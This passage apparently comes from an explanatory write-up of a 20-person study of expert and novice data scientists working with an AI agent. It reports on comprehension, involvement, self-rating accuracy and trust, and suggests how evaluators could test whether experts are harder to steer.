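Ma and colleagues counted eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their data-science experience and confidence. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's choices, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's output.

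After the task, experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, and novices averaged 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it. Expertise seems to help people understand an agent's work only if they get involved in it.

People who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood the result better (a rank correlation of 0.73) but finished less of the task (−0.59). This trade-off may partly reflect the 30-minute limit, since the company that designed the task as a hiring test gave applicants several days. With only 20 people and no random assignment, the study can't show that keeping more of the decisions caused the better understanding.

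Participants' ratings of their own involvement were unreliable, especially among novices. Before the task, participants rated how much they usually involve themselves in work with AI, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (full human involvement). The researchers then rated each session on the same scale. On average, novices rated themselves 1.08 points higher than the researchers did, and experts rated themselves 0.12 points lower. Some of this gap may arise because participants rated their usual work, while the researchers rated their involvement in an unfamiliar task. But only four of the 20 participants changed their rating after the session.

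Trust in AI was also a poor predictor of the quality of people's work. People who were more comfortable delegating to AI felt more confident in what they had produced (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

The study didn't randomise the agent's lean, so it can't show whether experts are harder to steer. An evaluator can find out by recruiting enough experts and novices, randomising the lean separately within each group and comparing their flip rates. She should also ask participants questions with right answers, because people can feel involved in a decision without understanding it. For the project request, she could ask how many hours the project would take and when it is due, if the request states both.
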